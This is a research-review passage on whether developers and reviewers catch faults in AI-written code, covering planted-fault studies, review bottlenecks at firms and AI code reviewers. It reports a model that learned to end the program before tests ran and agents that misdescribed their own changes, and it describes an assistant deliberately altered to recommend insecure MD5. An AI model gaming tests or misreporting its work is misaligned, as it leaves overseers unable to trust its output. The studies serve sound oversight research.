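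A warning might solve the problem if developers simply aren't paying attention. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested this with 76 freelancers who had to write code for storing passwords. A website should store each password as a hash, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the password. MD5 is an old hashing method that is now unsafe, partly because its speed lets attackers try huge numbers of guesses.

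In three of the experiment's four conditions, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5. The researchers tried reminding developers about security, warning them about insecure AI suggestions and giving them official guidelines on password storage. These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those who received a warning about the AI's recommendation still accepted a weak solution, wrongly believing it was secure. Many of them were confident in their choice.

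The 32% does not show how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many people would have accepted the code without it. The percentage may also come from a small group, since four equal groups would have had 19 people each. Still, the result helps explain why checks fail. In software, developers usually run short of attention before they run short of expertise, but these developers had been told where to look and still could not recognise the fault, so more time to check would not necessarily have helped them.

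### Patches that pass the tests but leave the flaw

Developers who cannot judge code by reading it often rely on tests, but a patch can pass every test they can see and still leave the vulnerability open. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call such a patch a "fake fix". To detect fake fixes, they designed an experiment with hidden tests that try to exploit the same flaw in other ways.

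In the online shop, a visible test might enter a known piece of attack text in the discount box. A developer or an AI assistant could pass that test by making the program reject that exact text. A hidden test would then try a differently worded attack, which would work if the program still inserted whatever the customer types into the database command. Sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately stops both attacks.

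One of the three repairs in the experiment by Oh and colleagues seems to have this weakness. The developer tried to prevent command injection by making the program reject internet addresses that contained either of two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted the code as secure, but the program still ran the address as part of a command, and an attacker could use another character, such as a semicolon, to add a second command. If that repair doesn't count, the catch rate falls from three in 36 to two in 36, or about 6%.

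Biolo and colleagues use six vulnerable pieces of Python code from real open-source projects, two for training and four for the experiment. Each participant repairs some with an AI assistant and some without. They can run the visible tests as often as they like, but the hidden tests run only once, after the final submission, and participants do not see the results. This prevents them from adjusting a patch until it passes the hidden tests.

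In a pilot, eight PhD students made 16 attempts with AI and 16 without. The AI was GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI.

| Result in the pilot | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the visible tests of ordinary function | 9 | 8 |
| Also passed all the security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

The pilot found two fake fixes in manual work and none with AI, the opposite of what Biolo and colleagues had predicted. But these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If fake fixes were equally likely with and without AI, both would still occur in the manual attempts about 24% of the time. Participants commented afterwards that changing a single line was sometimes enough to make the visible tests pass. They also said they knew little about the vulnerabilities and trusted the assistant's output with little checking.

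For the full experiment, the researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, offer a choice of newer but still small models, and allow 30 minutes for each repair instead of 20. The hidden tests will only detect attacks that the researchers thought of, so a patch that passes could still be unsafe. AI models can also learn to defeat tests on their own. Biolo and colleagues cite a model that was being trained to make tests pass and learned to end the program before the tests could run.

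### How far the results apply to ordinary work

None of these experiments measured how well professionals notice faults in their own companies' code while using a current AI model. A study by Steenhoek and colleagues, cited by Biolo and colleagues, comes closest. In it, 17 professional developers tried an AI security tool on production code, and only a quarter of the tool's suggested repairs were useful without significant problems. The researchers observed real work but did not plant faults, so they could not measure what share of faults the developers caught.

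The artificial setting probably made some participants less careful than they would be at work. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have paid less attention to security because the tasks were unrelated to their jobs. Participants were paid $12, and nobody would lose data if the code failed. At work, a developer might spend longer on code that handles social security numbers, or use a library their company had already approved.

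Other features of the experiments would also make faults easier to notice than at work. Perry and colleagues told participants in advance that the problems involved security, and Asare and colleagues asked explicitly for secure code. Faults were also unusually common. Every task in the poisoned-assistant experiment had at least one, whereas a developer at work may accept dozens of good suggestions before a dangerous one appears. In Anthropic's test with the dangerous command, testers refused less often later in a session, so a long run of harmless requests may well make people less alert.

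The age of the models matters most for experiments that compare coding with and without AI. Perry and colleagues and Sandoval and colleagues used Codex models from 2022, and current models probably make fewer elementary security mistakes. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI makes code less secure today. Experiments with planted faults stay relevant longer because the researchers choose the mistake. But people may trust a better assistant more, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to see than a fixed key or MD5.

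Most participants in the three earliest comparisons were students, but that alone is a weak reason to dismiss the findings. Oh and colleagues studied professionals, and those with the code-writing tool accepted most of the planted faults. Most developers in the Gemini study were freelancers or company employees, and they left most of the vulnerabilities in place with or without AI. Professional experience may help, but it does not guarantee that someone knows about a particular kind of attack.

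All of these experiments also stop before code review. At a catch rate of 8%, a developer would pass 92 out of 100 faults on to a reviewer. A reviewer who knows encryption might immediately notice a key in the program. But nine out of ten developers in the group without AI wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection themselves, so a reviewer with the same training could easily miss that fault too.

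## What happens to peer review when AI output rises

When a developer misses a fault in AI-written code, the colleague who reviews the pull request is usually the next person who can catch it. If the AI tool helps the developer write more code, that colleague has more to read. Researchers have studied how reviewers cope using company and open-source records, and their main findings seem to conflict. At firms that adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments. At a company that told its engineers to double their output, a growing share of code went through without a written comment from any person. In public projects on GitHub, reviews became faster and more lenient, but this also happened in projects without agents.

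### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton could therefore use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compared whole firms rather than individual developers.

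With coding assistants, lines of code rose by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase is statistically significant. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all of which are significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Teams resolve an issue once the code for it is in use. After firms adopted agents, the number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Epics, which are whole projects or features, showed a similar pattern. These counts could miss a real gain if teams had started putting more work into each issue, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need for each one. They found no change in the average.

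Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed the same size.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, using data from 655 firms up to August. Woodruff (2026) gives the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

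| Estimated change after firms adopt agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

Both versions show code increasing much more than finished work, but they differ on whether finished work increases at all. The November estimate of 13.7% is higher than the largest rise compatible with the August version's data. Firms may have become better at turning agents' code into products during 2026, or the change in the sample may account for the higher estimate. Either way, it is no longer safe to say that agents leave finished work unchanged.

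### How review becomes a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton explain the gap with a model in which AI affects both how much code engineers produce and how good that code is when it reaches review. Finished software needs both coding and review, so faster coding helps little if review cannot keep up. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, described by IT Brew, 85% believed that AI had moved the bottleneck away from writing code.

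Reviewers' workload depends on both the number of new pull requests and the share that need rework. At a hypothetical firm, reviewers have time to read 125 pull requests a week, including resubmissions. They send back 20%, which engineers fix and resubmit, so the firm approves 100 a week. The firm then adopts an agent, and its engineers open 123 new pull requests a week instead of 100. If reviewers still have time to read only 125, they still approve 100, and the queue grows by 23 a week.

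If the agent's drafts are also worse and reviewers send back 30%, the same 125 readings produce only about 88 approvals, fewer than before the firm had the agent. To approve all 123 pull requests, a 23% increase, reviewers would need about 154 readings a week at the old quality (23% more) and 176 at the lower quality (41% more).

Firms did shift effort towards review, but this did not prevent the delays. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. One difficulty is that reviewers need to know the code, and in 82.8% of reviews they already did. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and could look at the junior's work about once a week. An agent can help the junior engineer write more code in that week without giving the senior engineer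 more time to review it.

### Volume, draft quality and stricter rules

Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, which the higher number of pull requests would explain. But reviewers also wrote more comments on each change and sent changes back more often, and volume alone gives them no reason to do either. Larger changes don't explain this either, because with 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests, the average pull request would have grown by only about 6%.

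Once a reviewer had started, the review took 58.5% longer. The cause could be closer reading or more repairs. Reviewers with more to do may also have taken longer to return to each revised version, so volume may explain part of this delay as well.

Poorer drafts would better explain the additional comments and requests for changes, and Pipeline Mag favours this explanation. But reviewers could also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages that followed AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for all AI-generated code. A rule like this would lengthen the queue because fewer people could approve changes. It could also lead to more requests for changes, even if the code were no worse, because senior engineers might expect more.

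That account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. Even without a rule, reviewers may examine a change more critically if they know AI wrote it. To separate the effect of poorer drafts from that of stricter reviewing, researchers could ask the same reviewers to judge AI-written and human-written changes without telling them which are which. The evidence so far suggests that volume is not the only cause, but it can't show how much of the rest comes from code quality.

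Woodruff argues that the gap between the growth in pull requests and the growth in finished work consists of problems that reviewers caught. Some of it probably does. But changes still waiting for review would also create a gap, and a longer wait doesn't make them safer. Code that turned out to have little use would have the same effect on the gap.

The delays also give firms a reason to weaken review. Woodruff describes a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A firm could pursue the larger gain by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by approving more of them automatically. Both would shorten the time to approval, so no one could tell from approval time alone which the firm had done.

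### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. This was the company in the study by He and colleagues, who describe unusually favourable conditions there. It paid for AI tools without limiting how much engineers used them, and it had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

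Output barely changed when the target was announced. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with heavier use. Estimates of the increase range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and most are higher than 12% because they average the initial rise with the later growth. The company reached its target in the tenth month, April 2026, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to AI, a rise of about 46% at that month's level of use, because their preferred estimate excludes changes that affected everyone.

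The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The company mostly relied on automation to close this gap. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook the share with a human review soon after the announcement. Human review fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%. Substantive reviews, which He and colleagues define as those in which a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%.

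These percentages are shares of a rapidly growing total, so the table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the target. The counts are approximate because the shares and the volume may start from different months.

| Human review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Pull requests before | Pull requests by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
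| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on 65 pull requests, up from 39. But the number they approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the additional code did not receive it.

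When the review load doubles but the number of detailed reviews per person stays flat, a likely explanation for approvals without comment is that reviewers are paying less attention to each change. Such an approval does not prove that the reviewer was careless, though, especially if the AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points.

Delays followed the same pattern. The slowest tenth of pull requests took longer and longer at the end of 2025, and at the peak they took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. The overall figure fell in 2026, but for pull requests with substantive human review it was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. The company merged changes faster overall because fewer of them received substantive human review.

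He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company labelled as AI-written with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They went through no more rounds of revision, and people were just as likely to review them. He and colleagues suggest that reviewers engaged more with this code, which is possible, but the 20% is elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting for a reply.

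This comparison also leaves out any delay that affects all code equally. If a large number of AI-written changes slows a reviewer's responses to everyone, human-written pull requests will take longer too, and the difference between the two groups will understate the effect. Chen and Stratton compared whole firms, so their estimates can include this delay.

### What the flat revert rate shows

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, declined slightly at the company and did not rise when developers adopted AI. If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, engineers might have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues also found no sign that authors spent disproportionately more time on repairs after their AI-written changes. Authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of such a change, but they were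 also more likely to open a new feature there, so they were busier in general.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that reviewers caught as many errors as before. Engineers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change rather than repair it. The check on repairs counted only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it missed faults that surfaced later or that a colleague repaired. Bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

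When a company merges more pull requests, its revert rate can also fall even as the number of reverts rises. Suppose a company goes from merging 1,000 pull requests a month and reverting 20 to merging 2,000 and reverting 36. Its revert rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, but it has 16 more failures to deal with each month, not counting any that nobody has noticed. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose by about 40%.

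### How a control group changes the conclusion

He and his colleagues could compare developers who had adopted AI with those who had not, but all of them shared the same review system. They could therefore only describe how human review fell at one company over time. Review might have become less thorough even without AI, for example because of a wider change in how software teams work.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examined 669 developers in 103 GitHub repositories. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The changes resemble automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less once it seems to work, but they may have another cause.

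Awan therefore attributes the apparent decline in thoroughness to wider changes in software development. Reviewers may still be reading less closely, but the arrival of agents in their own project doesn't explain it.

AI could still be the underlying cause, because developers in the control repositories may use chat, code completion or an AI reviewer even where no agent activity is visible. If they do, comparing the two groups would hide any effect they share. The study is good evidence that the arrival of agents in a particular repository is not to blame, but it can't show how people would review code without AI.

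There is also less reason to expect a bottleneck in these projects. Awan found that developers' coding effort stayed stable after agents arrived, so reviewers may not have had much more to read. Developers did somewhat more testing, but the clearest effect was on pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer. Longer descriptions could help reviewers if they are accurate. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which agents occasionally misdescribed their own changes.

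Chen and Stratton also had a comparison group, so an industry-wide trend can't easily explain their result. They estimate that reviews slowed down relative to those at firms that had not yet adopted agents. If reviews were getting faster elsewhere, a firm's reviews could become slower in relative terms while still taking about as long as before.

### Agent pull requests that went in unchanged

Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, examined 1,664 merged pull requests by AI agents in 197 Python projects. In 75.6% of them, nobody revised the code between submission and merging.

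The agents added 12,343 methods, which are named blocks of code that each carry out a task. Developers deleted 323 of these, or 2.6%, before merging. In the pull requests that someone revised, the rate was 9.9%. Developers may have deleted a method because it was faulty, because the requirements had changed, or because the project already had code that did the same thing.

A pull request may have gone unrevised because it was correct from the start, too small to need changes, or never read. The 75.6% also excludes code that reviewers rejected, because Watanabe and colleagues included only merged pull requests. Without a comparison with human-written code, it is hard to tell from this figure whether people treat agents' code differently.

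*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which used a different measure, found that 54.9% of merged pull requests written with an agent contained only one commit, and that the share was similar for human-written ones. In both groups, pull requests that people revised typically had two further commits. Merging code as submitted was therefore common before agents, and a high rate of unrevised pull requests is not by itself a sign of over-reliance.

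Other records suggest that independent checks of agents' code were often limited in 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research that found no human review record for 61.4% of agent pull requests. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%, had any review comments. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the person or account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of human ones, though someone else may have reviewed the changes first.

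These habits may already have changed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public projects over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues' data come from the earlier part of this period, so their result may partly reflect how people treated agents when they were new.

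Agarwal and colleagues also show that the measured rate of independent review depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code receives more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is more cautious for oversight, because a developer may overlook the same things when checking the code as when writing the prompt.

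### Why firms responded differently

| Study | Setting | Comparison | Time taken by reviews | Other changes in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | Hundreds of firms | Firms that adopted agents later or never | Longer | More comments and requests for changes |
| He and colleagues | One company with a target | The same company over time | Longer where people wrote comments | More silent approvals and AI reviews |
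| Awan | 103 GitHub repositories | Developers in repositories without agents | Shorter in both groups | Less detailed and more permissive in both groups |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 197 Python projects | None | Not reported | 75.6% of merged pull requests unrevised |

A team with more code than it can review has to let the queue grow, look less closely at each change, or hand some of the review to AI. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied mostly seem to have let reviews slow down. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of them had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. At the company with the output target, detailed human reviews slowed, silent approvals became more common, and AI reviewed most of the code.

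Incentives may explain part of the difference. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so a long review queue made it harder to meet. He et al. found little sign that developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but approving code more readily would also have helped to meet it. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for Jellyfish may also be more disciplined than average about review. And an average across hundreds of firms can hide some that reacted as the company with the target did.

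Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of AI's effect on review from 3,100 articles and online discussions by practitioners. They conclude that whether review improves or declines with AI depends largely on the team's expertise and how it organizes review. This fits the differences between the studies, but the theory is a set of hypotheses, and the most vocal practitioners may not be typical.

Each response affects escaped defects differently. A team that lets the queue grow can keep its reviewers' catch rate steady, but it gives up speed. If reviewers look less closely, the catch rate will probably fall. If AI takes over some of the review, the result depends on how accurate the AI is and on whether people still check what it approves.

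### Why comments do not give a catch rate

Comments rose at Chen and Stratton's firms, while commented reviews fell at He and colleagues' company. Neither change is reliable evidence of whether reviewers caught more or fewer errors, because the number of comments also depends on how many defects reach review and how much people discuss other matters.

Suppose a team's 100 pull requests contain 40 defects when they reach review. Reviewers find 20 of these and write 80 comments about other things, such as naming and design. The table shows what could happen after two teams like this one adopt AI. All the numbers are invented, and reviewers write one comment for each defect they find.

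| Invented case | Defects reaching review | Defects found | Other comments | Total comments | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50% |
| First team after AI | 80 | 32 | 107 | 139 | 40% |
| Second team after AI | 20 | 12 | 48 | 60 | 60% |

The first team writes 39% more comments, roughly the same increase as in the November estimates, but its reviewers miss a larger share of the defects. The second team writes 40% fewer comments, and its reviewers miss a smaller share. With other numbers, the catch rate could just as easily move in the same direction as the number of comments.

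Findings from public records are no more consistent. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent pull requests than of human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on agent pull requests, even though these were smaller and merged faster. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each additional comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent ones. Long discussions may help people improve their changes, but may indicate that an agent's change has many problems.

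Counting comments also misses some of the most decisive reviews, because a reviewer who sees at once that a change is unsuitable can reject it without explaining why. According to research cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any comment on specific lines of code. A rejection doesn't always mean the code was defective, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

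To measure the catch rate, a company could add known defects to some pull requests, let colleagues review them as usual and, before release, remove any defects they missed. It could do this before and after adopting an agent, or when the review queue is short and when it is long. None of these studies did this, so they can show where reviewers' time went but not what share of errors reviewers found.

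## Whether AI reviewers help people find errors

An AI reviewer can advise a human reviewer, who reads its comments before deciding, or replace the human and approve changes itself. The company that set out to double its output, where AI reviews overtook human ones, used AI reviewers in both ways. He and colleagues report that the company later began approving some changes automatically.

When an AI reviewer advises a person, its value depends on the share of defects they catch together, which may be higher or lower than the share the person would catch alone. When the AI decides alone, only its own catch rate matters, and any defect it misses can reach customers.

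### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how accurate an AI reviewer is. Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of errors that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

Suppose a pull request contains 10 defects. One AI reviewer writes 30 comments, 8 of which identify real defects, so its recall is 80% and its precision is about 27%. Another writes 5 comments, 4 of them correct, so its recall is 40% and its precision is 80%. If a developer needs five minutes to check each comment, checking the first set takes two and a half hours and checking the second takes 25 minutes. The longer list is worth the time only if missing a defect would have serious consequences and the developer keeps reading carefully to the end of the list.

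### Developers who start from an AI review

Tufano and colleagues tested AI as an adviser by having 29 developers review small programs with planted issues. The developers wrote 24 reviews without help and 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, shorten or extend. For the other 24, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically.

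| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more issues, but not more of the planted ones. Most of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues and 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 raised. The reviews had no statistically significant effect on developers' time or confidence.

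GPT-4's reviews alone covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers given these reviews had also searched as effectively as those without help, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of roughly 71%. They found only about 50%, so the reviews seem to have replaced much of their own search. Consistent with this, developers without help commented on many different parts of the code, while those given a review commented mostly on the lines it had flagged.

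The sample was small, however, so according to the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's reviews could have either halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue.

Developers kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in GPT-4's reviews, or about 81%, although the paper gives the share as 89%. They kept nearly everything in the complete reviews. This shows that people use good advice, but the complete reviews contained no planted false claims, so this result doesn't show whether developers would have noticed bad advice. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's comments.

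### CriticGPT and the price of finding more bugs

OpenAI obtained a more favourable result with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, and it wanted to help them notice errors in ChatGPT's answers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

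CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The choice of bugs should have made this harder, because the contractors who inserted them were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers also compared reviews of code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, including reviews that contractors wrote by editing CriticGPT's.

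| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT could find more bugs by writing longer reviews, but these also contained more false claims. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate reviews for each piece of code and choosing one based on its predicted quality plus a bonus for length. Contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of bug coverage.

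CriticGPT also helped people find errors that others had missed. The researchers ran it on answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated as flawless. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. In a separate check without CriticGPT, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

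OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no benefit. OpenAI both built the tool and ran the test.

The results of the two experiments can be reconciled, because in both, people who started from an AI review covered roughly what the AI had covered and added little. CriticGPT's reviews were better than the contractors' own, so starting from them helped. The contractors mainly contributed by removing some of the false claims. Developers gained nothing by starting from GPT-4's reviews, which contained slightly fewer of the planted issues than developers found alone.

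Current AI reviewers are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, so their advice should help more often. But the code in both experiments was short, and neither shows how well people correct an AI reviewer that is usually right.

### What developers do with AI comments at work

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, university researchers Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, in 239 public projects, using data from September 2023 to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, while the rest led to discussion.

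These figures cover only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments in those projects. The true acceptance rate could be higher, because developers who agree may just fix the code, while those who disagree have more reason to write back. It could also be lower if developers ignored most of the other comments.

Developers rejected 35.8% of comments about what the code does and 25.1% of comments about how easy it is to maintain as false, redundant or outside the scope of the change. Some of the rejected comments may have been right, since developers can misjudge code. In the experiments with planted security faults, many developers were confident in unsafe code.

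*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for 54,713 comments by three other AI reviewers. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But marking a comment as resolved only closes the discussion, which a developer can do without changing the code.

Developers sometimes accept a comment but leave the discussion unresolved. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and explained that the code was intentional in 112, and the AI was wrong in 67.

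Developers were most likely to resolve comments that included replacement code. They can apply such code with a click, so the higher rate may reflect convenience as much as quality.

Company figures have the same weakness. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but warns that closing a discussion does not mean anyone fixed the problem. By contrast, Cynthia and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

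None of these figures shows whether AI comments reduce the number of defects that reach customers. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed as future research both tracking defects in AI-written pull requests after they are merged and testing whether review by another AI improves those pull requests.

### AI reviewers that decide alone

When an AI reviewer makes the decision, its most dangerous mistake is to approve wrong code that looks right and passes its tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested for this mistake in November 2026 with 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later check of every label.

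Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. Only the experiment with Opus, the strongest of the three, was registered in advance.

| Model | Effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
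|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
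| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting caught only 55% of the wrong changes. The AI reviewer in the astrophysics pipeline rejected nearly all the planted defects it saw, but errors that agents make naturally and that a set of tests misses are probably harder to recognise. Shen and colleagues estimate that if one in six incoming changes is wrong, about one in eleven of the changes accepted by Opus at high effort would still be wrong.

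In 111 of the 290 cases where a model accepted a wrong change, its own comments described the defect that the stricter test checks for. Haiku at high effort did this for 16 of the 28 wrong changes it accepted.

For example, an AI reviewer might notice that a fix for expired discount codes still accepts a code the customer entered before it expired, but approve the fix because the request did not mention that case.

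The same AI could therefore be more useful as an adviser. Across all nine settings, the models rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews, but they described the tested defect in 257. A person who read the comments and recognised which ones mattered could have caught some of the defects that the AI let through. AI models classified these comments, and no person checked the results.

Some of the changes may also have been reasonable to accept. An AI model judged that for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request did not require what the stricter test checked. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of these 32 and 8 of the other 23. Those 23 alone are too few to show that more effort helps.

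Opus may also have memorized Django's official fixes during training. Given only the description of a problem, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fix that did not appear in the description. In reviews where memorization seemed to determine the verdict, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in the other reviews. Opus may have accepted wrong changes because they resembled the fixes it had memorized, but those changes may also have been harder to judge.

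Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI review each change before it enters the shared codebase. The researchers conclude that none of the nine settings is a strong safeguard, which is an unfavorable result for such tools.

To limit the risk, Meta lets AI replace human reviewers only on changes the company considers fairly safe. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written by Meta staff, describes the system, called RADAR. It applies fixed rules, predicts how risky each change is, and has an AI reviewer read the code. To approve a change, the AI must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of edits, such as removing unused code. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a person.

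RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But this doesn't show that AI review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles changes that Meta expects to be safe.

An example in the paper shows how much selection could matter. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, a change in that group is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as a change in the other 90%. That gap would exist even without any code review.

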